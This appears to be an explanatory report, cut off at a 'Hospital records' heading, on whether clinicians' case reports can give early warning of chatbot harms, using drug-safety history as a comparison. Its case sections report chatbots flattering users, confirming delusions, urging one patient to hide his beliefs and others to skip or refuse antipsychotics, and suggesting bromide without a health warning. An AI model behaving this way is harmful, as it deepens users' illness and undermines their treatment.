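# Clinical case reports as an early warning of harmful AI behavior

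## How medicine uses single cases as warnings

People use AI chatbots for work and study, and also for company, medical questions and talking through distress. Some users have come to harm while doing so, and doctors have begun to publish reports of these cases. Most describe delusions that a chatbot appeared to confirm, and some describe bad medical advice. The companies that build the underlying models, and outside researchers, look for harmful behavior by testing the models directly. Do doctors notice that a chatbot is harming users before the people testing the models do? If so, how reliable are their reports?

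Medicine has used single cases as warnings of harm from drugs for over sixty years and has a vocabulary for it. A *case report* is a clinician's published account of one patient: the symptoms, tests, treatment and outcome. A *case series* describes several patients, usually three to ten (Nissen and Wynn, 2014, *The clinical case report*). An *adverse event* is any harm that follows exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it, such as a heart attack in the week after a first tablet. A *signal* is information suggesting a new link between a product and a harm that deserves investigation. Many signals for drugs come from *spontaneous reporting*, a system that relies on clinicians, patients or companies to send in suspected adverse events and doesn't count the people who took the drug and stayed well.

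Case reports also supply a numerator but no denominator, as Nissen and Wynn observe. A reader learns that someone was harmed, but not how many users were not harmed. To judge whether a handful of cases is unusual, the reader also needs the *background rate*, which is how often the harm occurs in a population regardless of the product.

A few psychiatric terms recur in the chatbot cases. *Psychosis* is a loss of contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. A *delusion* is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. *Mania* is a period of abnormally high mood and energy with little sleep, sometimes with delusions. Writers use *AI-associated psychosis* as a descriptive label for psychosis in which chatbot use appears to play some part, but it is not a recognized diagnosis.

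The model behavior that most worries clinicians is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Researchers can test for it in a *laboratory evaluation*, which runs a model on prepared or simulated conversations before or after release. For example, a researcher might write messages from an imaginary user who believes his neighbors are spying on him, feed them to the model, and score how often the replies go along with the belief. Because such a test involves no patients, it cannot show by itself that anyone falls ill.

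### From three births to a withdrawal

The standard example of a warning from the clinic concerns thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched in November 1957 and marketed as almost non-toxic. The Distillers Company sold it under licence in Britain and, from August 1960, in Australia, where pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *The History of Thalidomide*, a chapter on the drug's development and testing, describes the Australian warning almost day by day.

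On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician at the Women's Hospital in Sydney, delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and phocomelia, a severe shortening or absence of the long bones, in both arms. The hospital had 4,000 births a year, and McBride, with seven years' standing, had never seen a case there. A second child with similar limbs was born twenty days later and a third on 8 June. McBride went through the case notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug the three mothers had received. On 13 June, forty days after the first birth, he persuaded the hospital to stop using it, with these three cases as his evidence.

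McBride told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to pass his concern to London. He also twice asked the professor of pharmacology in Sydney to test the drug in animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the cost. The London office did not receive McBride's report until 21 November, more than five months after the hospital had acted. Five days earlier, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had written to Grünenthal about malformed children whose mothers had taken the drug. After these two reports, the companies withdrew it from the German and British markets within weeks.

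McBride's letter to *The Lancet* came out on 16 December. It was the first published record of the danger, but Nissen and Wynn point out that Distillers had announced the withdrawal of thalidomide two weeks before. Private warnings had prompted that decision. McBride wrote that congenital abnormalities occur in about 1.5% of babies, but that he had seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He did not say how many women the second figure was based on. He ended by asking whether other doctors had seen the same thing.

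Germany had far more cases but took far longer to identify the cause. Lenz asked one affected family for every drug the mother had taken, and they gave him a list of ten that omitted thalidomide. In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, found thalidomide in five of 20 case histories but stopped suspecting the drug because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. When he rechecked his enlarged collection in November, he found 34 mothers who had taken it.

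McBride was well placed to notice the harm because he had prescribed thalidomide liberally himself, as Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist at Leiden, points out in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* (2003). Vandenbroucke also attributes the detection to the appearance of the defect, phocomelia, which was striking and almost unheard of. Psychiatrists have neither advantage with chatbots. They do not prescribe them and may learn of a patient's use only by asking, and they see psychosis every week.

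Laboratory evidence that thalidomide caused malformations came only after the clinical reports. No one had given the drug to pregnant animals before doctors gave it to pregnant women. It had looked harmless in Grünenthal's toxicity studies because the mice absorbed so little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, later found that a finely ground preparation in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. After the clinical warnings reached him, Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits. He published the resulting malformations in April 1962, five months after the withdrawal, which showed that animal tests could detect the harm once researchers knew what to look for.

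A warning about a lesser harm from thalidomide had meanwhile inadvertently helped keep the drug off the American market. On 31 December 1960 Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, described in the *British Medical Journal* four patients with tingling, cold hands and feet after 18 months to two years on thalidomide. Word of the nerve damage helped alert Frances Kelsey, who was evaluating the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the resulting delay lasted until the birth defects came to light. Elsewhere thalidomide severely damaged more than 10,000 children, and about 40% of the children born with such damage died in their first year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Apology to all Australians affected by the thalidomide tragedy*. Spontaneous reporting systems date from the aftermath, according to *Adverse drug reactions monitoring*, a review of drug surveillance.

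### How often the warnings held up

The thalidomide warning is famous because it was right, so a fairer test of such warnings is to follow up all those from a given period. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) did this for 1963, the year before Britain started its yellow-card reporting scheme. He collected the first reports of new suspected reactions from four leading medical journals and checked what had become of them 18 years later.

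Venning reviewed 52 reports of suspected adverse drug reactions, of which five came from deliberate studies and 47 were anecdotal. Venning judged that 28 of the anecdotal reports had been convincing when they first appeared. In these cases, the patient had collapsed immediately, the damage was exactly where the drug had entered the body, the reaction had returned when the patient took the drug again, or the reaction followed from the drug's known pharmacology. The other 19 had no such support, but seven of them were later confirmed and 12 were still unconfirmed.

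The success rate is therefore 35 of 47, about three in four, or 7 of 19, a little over one in three, depending on which reports are counted. Venning thought the second figure mattered more for policy, because a regulator cannot sensibly act on a class of reports if two-thirds of them may be false alarms. He did not claim that the remaining 12 were all false. Eight concerned rare conditions that may have been real reactions too infrequent for anyone to see twice.

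The other four reports concerned common conditions and are more instructive for chatbots. One was of hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. Venning gave no weight to the further anecdotes that followed over the years, because hair loss is common enough for them to accumulate whether or not the pill causes it. But a report of this type can be right. Another of the 1963 letters linked the pill to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it was generally accepted only after controlled studies, 13 years after the first report. Psychosis, mania and suicide also occur without chatbots, at rates well above that of missing limbs. A chatbot case therefore looks much more like the heart attack report than like thalidomide, and collecting similar cases will not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

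Later follow-ups look worse, mainly because few of the warnings were checked. In 2006, Yoon Loke and co-workers reported on 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in 1997. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) restate the result in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*. Almost six years after publication, 52 of the 63 (83%) had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported three of the other 11. Three out of 63 (5%) is not a success rate, because it is unknown whether the 52 unevaluated warnings were correct.

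The 2024 study covered a newer type of warning, which comes from searching large databases of spontaneous reports for events reported more often with one drug than with others. Loke and colleagues found 56 suspected new reactions, to 24 drugs, that analysts had published from such searches between 2017 and 2021. By June 2023, no later study had confirmed any of them, and a cohort study had found no association for one. Bigger databases and faster statistics had helped analysts find more signals but had not led to the studies needed to test them.

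Doctors still need anecdotal reports. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, Venning (1983) traced how doctors discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always anecdotal.

### How long action took

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, listed medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013, and looked up the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 330 of the 462 (71%), the best evidence was case reports, but this category also includes case-control studies, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched in 2000–2008, though the last figure covers only 26 drugs.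 Because the sample includes only withdrawn drugs, it shows how much weight regulators have put on case reports but not how often the reports were right.

Half of the drugs had been on sale for at least eight years before anyone published the reaction that later led to their withdrawal. The median time from that first report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the two medians were four years and three years. Faster first reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. Withdrawals were also uneven across countries, with 43 products withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country.

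Prior knowledge of a reaction also affects how soon a signal emerges, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, an analysis of reports to the FDA. It identifies unknown reactions as the ones that need faster detection. The same probably applies to chatbots. Once newspapers have made the idea of chatbot delusions familiar, clinicians will ask about chatbots and write up what they hear, and the number of reports will rise even if the number of patients does not.

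### What changes when the product is a chatbot

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They recommend adverse event reporting, which medicine already uses, to catch harms that occur after release. However, the effects of a chatbot are much harder to study than those of a drug.

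A chatbot can change without notice, whereas the thalidomide in McBride's hospital was the same compound that Somers gave to rabbits months later. A chatbot's developer can replace the model, or alter the rules it follows on sensitive subjects, and the user may see no difference. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, notes that replies to suicide-related prompts can shift over time as models and policies change. A useful case report therefore needs the model version and the date, but the patient may not know either. The model may also no longer be available when the report is published, and then no laboratory can repeat the exposure.

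A chatbot also answers each user differently, so two patients who used the same one may have read nothing in common, whereas two women who took thalidomide took the same drug. Hudon adds that harm may arise from the system, the user's vulnerability and the stresses in the user's life acting together, so the model's output alone may not explain it. If a model tends to agree with users (sycophancy), part of what a deluded patient reads is the patient's own belief repeated, so the illness has helped to produce the text that a doctor might suspect of causing it.

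Chatbots also have no fixed dose. Venning counted it as good evidence when reactions clustered at the top of a drug's normal dose range. With a chatbot one could count hours, messages, or weeks of use, but none of these is obviously the right unit, because someone could spend the same afternoon on homework help or on a private revelation. Working from press stories, Hudon sorted intensity of use into daily use, several hours a day, and emotional dependence, though the last describes the user's state more than how much they use the chatbot.

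A chatbot is easier to deal with than a drug in two ways. A developer can change it for everyone at once without depriving patients of a treatment, so a good warning could lead to action far sooner than the history of drug warnings suggests. Chatbot use also leaves a *conversation log*, the stored record of a user's exchanges. If a patient has kept the log and agrees to share it, a psychiatrist can read what the chatbot wrote and when.

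## What clinicians have reported about chatbot harms

Psychiatrists have read the patient's chat log in only a few of the published cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had no history of psychosis or mania. She understood how language models work but had not used a chatbot before.

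She started with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. She asked some mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she typed in details about him and asked for "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

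Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking fast and believing that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it about a boy she liked. An automatic upgrade had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital.

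Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log of the first episode that the chatbot helped to form the delusion, whereas a television or radio that seems to address a psychotic patient is only the passive object of a delusion. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they accept that this suggests a more coincidental role for the chatbot. Because sleep loss and the stimulant preceded both episodes, they are at least as plausible a cause as the chatbot.

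*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which drugs are an even stronger explanation. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to a London emergency department a week after taking a large amount of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights, and he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had also been talking at length to GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration".

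He gave the psychiatrists a transcript that runs from the days after the drugs to his wait in the emergency department. ChatGPT advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, but most of its replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight and praised him for checking in, which implied that his asking was evidence he wasn't manic.

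ChatGPT also told him "You're not crazy", the same phrase it had used with Ms. A. She was asking about a dead brother and he was asking whether he had created a parallel universe, but both were using GPT-4o. Two logs are too few to show that the model wrote this regularly. Still, its developer can look for that specific phrase, which would not be possible with only a description of the patients' symptoms.

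Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of this man's mania and call ChatGPT's contribution speculative, but its part in his refusal of treatment is clearer. Emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he cited the chatbot's advice when he declined. Psychiatrists detained him because his disinhibited behavior put him and others at risk. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks but was still mildly manic when he entered a private hospital, where he stopped the olanzapine against advice and recovered over a six-week stay. Shah and Morrin found no request for flattery in the transcript, though he may have made one in another chat they did not see.

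The case of a Danish man in his twenties is the hardest of these to explain without the chatbot. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs. He was under strain because he was finishing a master's thesis, several relatives were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. About three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer seemed to him to come from something that knew him. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies endorsed these ideas, linked them to news events, and advised him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

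He contacted several politicians and spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He mentioned to the staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but they did not pursue it, and he kept writing to the chatbot from the ward. He left on the fifth day at his own request, when his doctors thought he was no longer psychotic. He later told them he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. He never took the olanzapine they prescribed. Seven months after discharge he was well and working full time.

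ChatGPT's role became known only because the patient, about six months after leaving hospital, read a newspaper article about American cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole log and saw how grandiose the delusions had been, which the ward had not fully grasped. This settled the diagnosis as mania with psychotic symptoms. Patient and psychiatrist both believe he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. They may be right, but a first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood and under stress, and seven months is too short to rule out bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania and depression recur.

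The youngest patient did receive that diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages she had sent over the previous three months to a chatbot that Aquilina does not name. The chatbot had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She recalled talking to it for five hours a night, "like a replacement friend".

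Her mania resolved in three weeks with olanzapine, a short course of sedatives and intensive treatment at home. About two months after the first visit she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder, had probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. The chatbot may have triggered a first episode that was already likely, kept her awake until one began, or only supplied the content of her delusions.

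### Cases without a log

Other clinicians have relied on what patients and relatives told them. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when his heavy chatbot use began. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had barely improved, and his parents noticed that he was spending most evenings alone online. A peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that the man talked for hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

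His psychiatrists switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a tablet. They agreed a plan with him to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks, and they did not argue with him about whether Noah was right. Over three months his delusions weakened, and he grew disappointed with Noah for misleading him. The improvement fits the idea that missed doses had been the problem, though he was also using the chatbot less and seeing more people. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a "scenario" and a "vignette", which leaves some doubt about how closely it follows a single patient.

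Like the man in London, this patient had psychotic symptoms for reasons other than the chatbot, and the clearest harm the chatbot did was to turn him against his medication. Psychiatrists can address that harm without first deciding whether chatbots cause psychosis.

A chatbot can become part of a delusion without stating anything false. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was unhappy in her marriage, caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, and preparing to return to a demanding job. She began using a chatbot for emotional support, and within months was talking to it for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wished her husband would say that she concluded he was secretly writing them. Later she began to feel that the chatbot knew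 her thoughts before she typed them.

She recovered over several weeks with an antipsychotic, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. Treuer and Incze do not name the chatbot or quote it. They point out that the order might be reversed, since people who are lonely or becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot's company.

The thinnest of the psychiatric reports, *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), comes from New Hampshire. It describes a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he believed unseen forces were targeting him for his work with AI. He had been writing about AI and "quantum research" and using AI tools to answer questions and generate symbols. His father said he was working longer and longer hours and hardly sleeping. He also used cannabis and, according to his father, growth hormone and testosterone. Such substances had made him psychotic before.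 He declined admission and left the next day.

Caldwell and Ho think AI probably worsened the man's symptoms by keeping him working when he should have been asleep. They don't name a product or report any reply that confirmed a delusion. His fears about AI are poor evidence that AI caused them, because patients have long had delusions about whatever technology was new.

Some of the reported harms are much milder than psychosis. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties in treatment for anxiety and depression, who had always sought reassurance from others. She told her therapist, without prompting, that she feared she was becoming dependent on ChatGPT because she was struggling to complete tasks without it. She was working and seeing friends, and her problem would not have brought her to an emergency department.

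### Harm from medical advice

The first case reports came from doctors outside psychiatry. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties, a patient at a Swiss hospital, who had episodes of double vision in the days after catheter ablation for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed the procedure told him that the symptom was harmless, and that he should see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it returned. When it did, the man already suspected a stroke but hoped for an explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure.

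ChatGPT answered that it was possible and usually soon passed, and told him to inform his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode. By then he had numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, but scans showed no stroke and the symptoms cleared within an hour of his reaching the stroke unit. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that is often a warning sign of a stroke. He went home after two days with different medication and no lasting damage.

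The report's title blames ChatGPT more than the facts support, because a doctor had already reassured the man and his question did not mention stroke. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the symptom could be a stroke, it answered that it could and urged them not to delay seeking care. Google's chatbot Bard advised seeing a doctor right away when given the patient's original wording. The man found his doctor's explanation partly incomprehensible and ChatGPT's answer "valuable, precise and understandable".

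In the best-known medical case, a chatbot's advice may have led to a poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. At first he denied taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

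An odd blood result led them to suspect bromide, which was once common in sedatives and which some laboratory machines misread as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and eaten it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic, and was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks after discharge.

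Because of the blood test, bromide is a far more certain cause than any proposed in the chatbot delusion cases. The evidence that ChatGPT led the patient to take bromide is weaker, because it rests on his memory. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw his chat log, and they inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. He may have read a similar answer, perhaps about cleaning products. After the report came out in August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson referred Live Science to the company's terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*).

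Asking a chatbot about symptoms can also help patients. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 case report, describes a man in his early sixties who mistook his chest discomfort, toothache and cold sweat for a dental problem or fatigue. He typed the symptoms into a generative AI system, and its response prompted him to seek emergency care for what proved to be a heart attack. He and the Swiss patient both asked a chatbot whether to worry, with opposite results. Neither report shows which result is more common.

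### What the reports record and omit

The table compares the nine patients whose harm clinicians have described most fully.

| Report | Patient | Chatbot and version | Conversation log | Other possible factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Woman, 26 | GPT-4o, later GPT-5 | Read for the first episode | Stimulant, sleep loss, mood disorder | Recovered from two episodes |
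| Shah and Morrin | Man, 30s | GPT-4o | One chat read and quoted | Psilocybin and other drugs, sleep loss | Recovered |
| Danish first-episode mania | Man, 20s | ChatGPT, version not given | Read in full after discharge | Thesis, illness in the family | Recovered |
| Aquilina | Girl, 13 | Not named | Found by parents, contents summarized | Virus, caffeine, family history | Mania resolved, bipolar diagnosis |
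| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Man, 19 | Not named | None cited | Existing psychosis, poor insight | Improved on injections |
| Treuer and Incze | Woman, 30 | Not named | None cited | Sleep loss, marital and work stress | Recovered gradually |
| Caldwell and Ho | Man, 41 | Not named | None cited | Cannabis, probable steroids, earlier psychosis | Left next day, no follow-up |
| Eichenberger and colleagues | Man, 60 | ChatGPT, 3.5 or 4.0 inferred | Unavailable | Own diet experiment | Recovered |
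| Saenger and colleagues | Man, 60s | ChatGPT 3.5 | Excerpt printed | Earlier reassurance from a doctor | No lasting damage |

Long sessions are the most consistent feature of the psychiatric reports. All seven patients spent long stretches with a chatbot or other AI tools, often at night, and five had lost a lot of sleep. The sleep loss is hard to interpret because it can both trigger mania and result from it, and because people who are awake at night have few others to talk to. The Danish man is a partial exception, since his family thought he was sleeping less at the start but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night.

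In three cases, those of Ms. A, the man in London and the Danish man, clinicians confirmed from the chat logs that the chatbot had endorsed delusional ideas. The reports on the 13-year-old and the 19-year-old describe similar replies but do not quote them at length. The software developer remembered her chatbot's replies as warm and validating. Nothing is known about the replies the man in New Hampshire read.

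Some of this consistency probably comes from how doctors choose cases. A psychiatrist is more likely to ask about chatbot use, and to write up the case, when a patient has talked to a chatbot all night than when a patient used one twice for recipes before becoming ill.

Most of the reports lack the details that a developer would need to reproduce the exchange. Only three give the model version with confidence, and four don't name the product. None fully describes the settings, such as custom instructions or the memory feature that carries details from one conversation into the next. The 19-year-old's plan included turning memory off, so it was presumably on, but what it had stored is unknown. Even Shah and Morrin, whose transcript is the most informative in print, could not rule out that the chatbot had been given instructions elsewhere. They suggest that clinicians should routinely ask patients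 which models they use, how often and for what purpose. Pierre's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plans to review patients' chat logs with researchers at Stanford, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

Published reports cover only some of the patients whom clinicians have seen. One psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. The article also mentions a healthcare professional who was on ADHD medication and whose brother had died. She is almost certainly Ms. A, so adding press accounts to journal reports risks counting the same person twice.

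Reviews can also inflate the number by counting publications as cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but its table lists 35 publications, including ethics articles, literature reviews and a 2005 experiment on attachment to computers. The review classifies only four simply as case reports, all of which appear in the table above. It also lists a series by Altinisik and colleagues on three autistic males aged 14, 17 and 30 who used ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The harms included mania that led to three hospital stays, severe depression with self-harm, and one death by suicide. The review does not record whether clinicians had treated the three or had taken their histories from other accounts.

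### What a case adds to a test score

Most of these reports are too incomplete to serve as experiments, but they record the order of events in one person's life, which a test score leaves out. The Danish man went from everyday tasks to his diary, then to a sense that ChatGPT knew him, and then to a secret movement and the grounds of parliament. Testing the model on his last message alone would miss this progression. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbots for mental health safety, argues that risk builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. It adds that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can do harm even when no message is overtly unsafe. The software developer's history fits this description closely, since a scorer might have approved every reply she received.

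The same gap exists in physical medicine. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a 2026 test in which several models answered 25 patient questions about hemorrhoids and none gave directly harmful advice. Such a test scores the answers, and the Swiss patient's answer might have passed too, since it told him to inform his doctor. He was harmed because he wanted to hear that he could stay at home and found enough in the reply to justify doing so.

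The order of events can also suggest that the chatbot did not cause the psychosis. The man in London took the drugs before the conversation he shared with his psychiatrists, and the 19-year-old believed he was receiving coded messages before he spent his evenings with Noah. In both cases the chatbot may have prolonged the illness or obstructed treatment, but it is unlikely to have started the psychosis. The software developer had used a chatbot for about a year before she sought help, and the published history does not establish whether her chatbot use or her illness came first.

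## Counts from user accounts, press reports and hospital records

The published cases are too few to show how common these harms are or which of them are typical. Researchers have looked for larger numbers in accounts volunteered by users and their families, press articles and hospital records, but the results are hard to reconcile. Four of 185 volunteered accounts involve a suicide death, compared with more than half of the press articles with a known outcome. Researchers at one large American medical center found only 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis among more than 200,000 who had received mental health care there.

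### Accounts sent to a support group

The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people affected by chatbot use, has an online form where users, relatives and friends can describe what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers discarded 52 of the 237 responses, mostly because they were blank, were duplicates or had too little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mainly relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians then recorded what each account described. The support group had removed names and contact details before sharing the data, so the researchers could not confirm diagnoses or ask follow-up questions.

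The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), although they agreed only moderately about which accounts contained them. Grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35, and 47 of the 102 people believed that the AI was conscious. According to the accounts, 39 of the 185 people went into hospital, 31 lost a job and four died by suicide.

In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. It may have done so in many of the others too, but the raters had no conversation logs, and the form for relatives had no question about the chatbot's replies. The accounts probably also omit warnings from the chatbot, since someone writing to a support group about harm has little reason to mention them. Only three of the 185 accounts describe a chatbot challenging a belief, whereas the logs of Ms. A and the man in London both contain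 cautions alongside the encouragement.

Users and the people around them gave quite different pictures:

| Feature | Accounts from users (95) | Accounts from others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Apparent first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Chatbot confirmed beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

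Relatives see a person withdraw and stop listening to them, but they often have not seen the chats. Users have read every reply, but they may not recognize that they are ill, which clinicians call loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues point out that relatives may also write in mainly about the more severe cases. Some of the gap probably comes from the questionnaire, because the relatives' form asked directly whether the person had become isolated and listed isolation, delusions and psychosis as harms to tick.

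The forms also distort the figure for earlier illness. Across all 185 accounts, 32% mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the relatives' form did not ask about one. The share among users writing about themselves was 55%, which is the better figure and suggests that many of these people were already vulnerable.

Only 86 accounts give a date for the start of the harm, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that chatbot use was growing, and that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations. The form also went online in August 2025, and people tend to report recent experiences, so the dates would probably have clustered around then regardless of what OpenAI did to the model.

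### Press coverage

Hudon's press review, which supplied the categories of chatbot use discussed earlier, covers 71 articles about 36 cases. Hudon searched Google News in English and French and screened the first 100 results for each query. The search covered articles from November 2022 onward, but all the qualifying articles were published between September 2025 and January 2026.

The review's best-known result is that suicide deaths account for 35 of 61 "cases" (57%), followed by psychiatric hospitalization with 12. These 61 must be the articles in which the coders could classify the outcome, because the review has only 36 cases in all. A death that ten outlets covered is therefore counted ten times. The same repeated counting affects the finding that 19 of 21 entries about minors were fatal, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, and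 they may describe only a few families. The tables count articles throughout, so readers cannot work out from them how many people died.

The search terms also favored the result. Hudon supplemented the main query with five others, three of which included the words "suicide" or "self harm". Two of those three also named a product, ChatGPT or Character AI. No query mentioned mania. The review also excluded harms outside psychiatry, so the man with bromide poisoning would have qualified only because he became psychotic.

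Lawsuits shape what journalists cover. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Hudon explains that litigation gives a journalist a ready narrative, named people and documents such as chat transcripts. More than half of the articles with coded evidence relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, which are stronger evidence than most published case reports provide. However, a family or its lawyers may have chosen the excerpts, and a complaint's claims about a chatbot's role remain allegations. Only one article relied on police or medical records, and only four of the 71 articles discussed another possible explanation, while nearly all the clinicians' reports do.

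Press coverage is still valuable for fatal cases. None of the nine patients in the earlier table died, and clinicians usually write up patients they have had the chance to treat. If someone dies without seeing a psychiatrist, the public can learn of the case only through relatives, the police, a court or a newspaper.

### Hospital records

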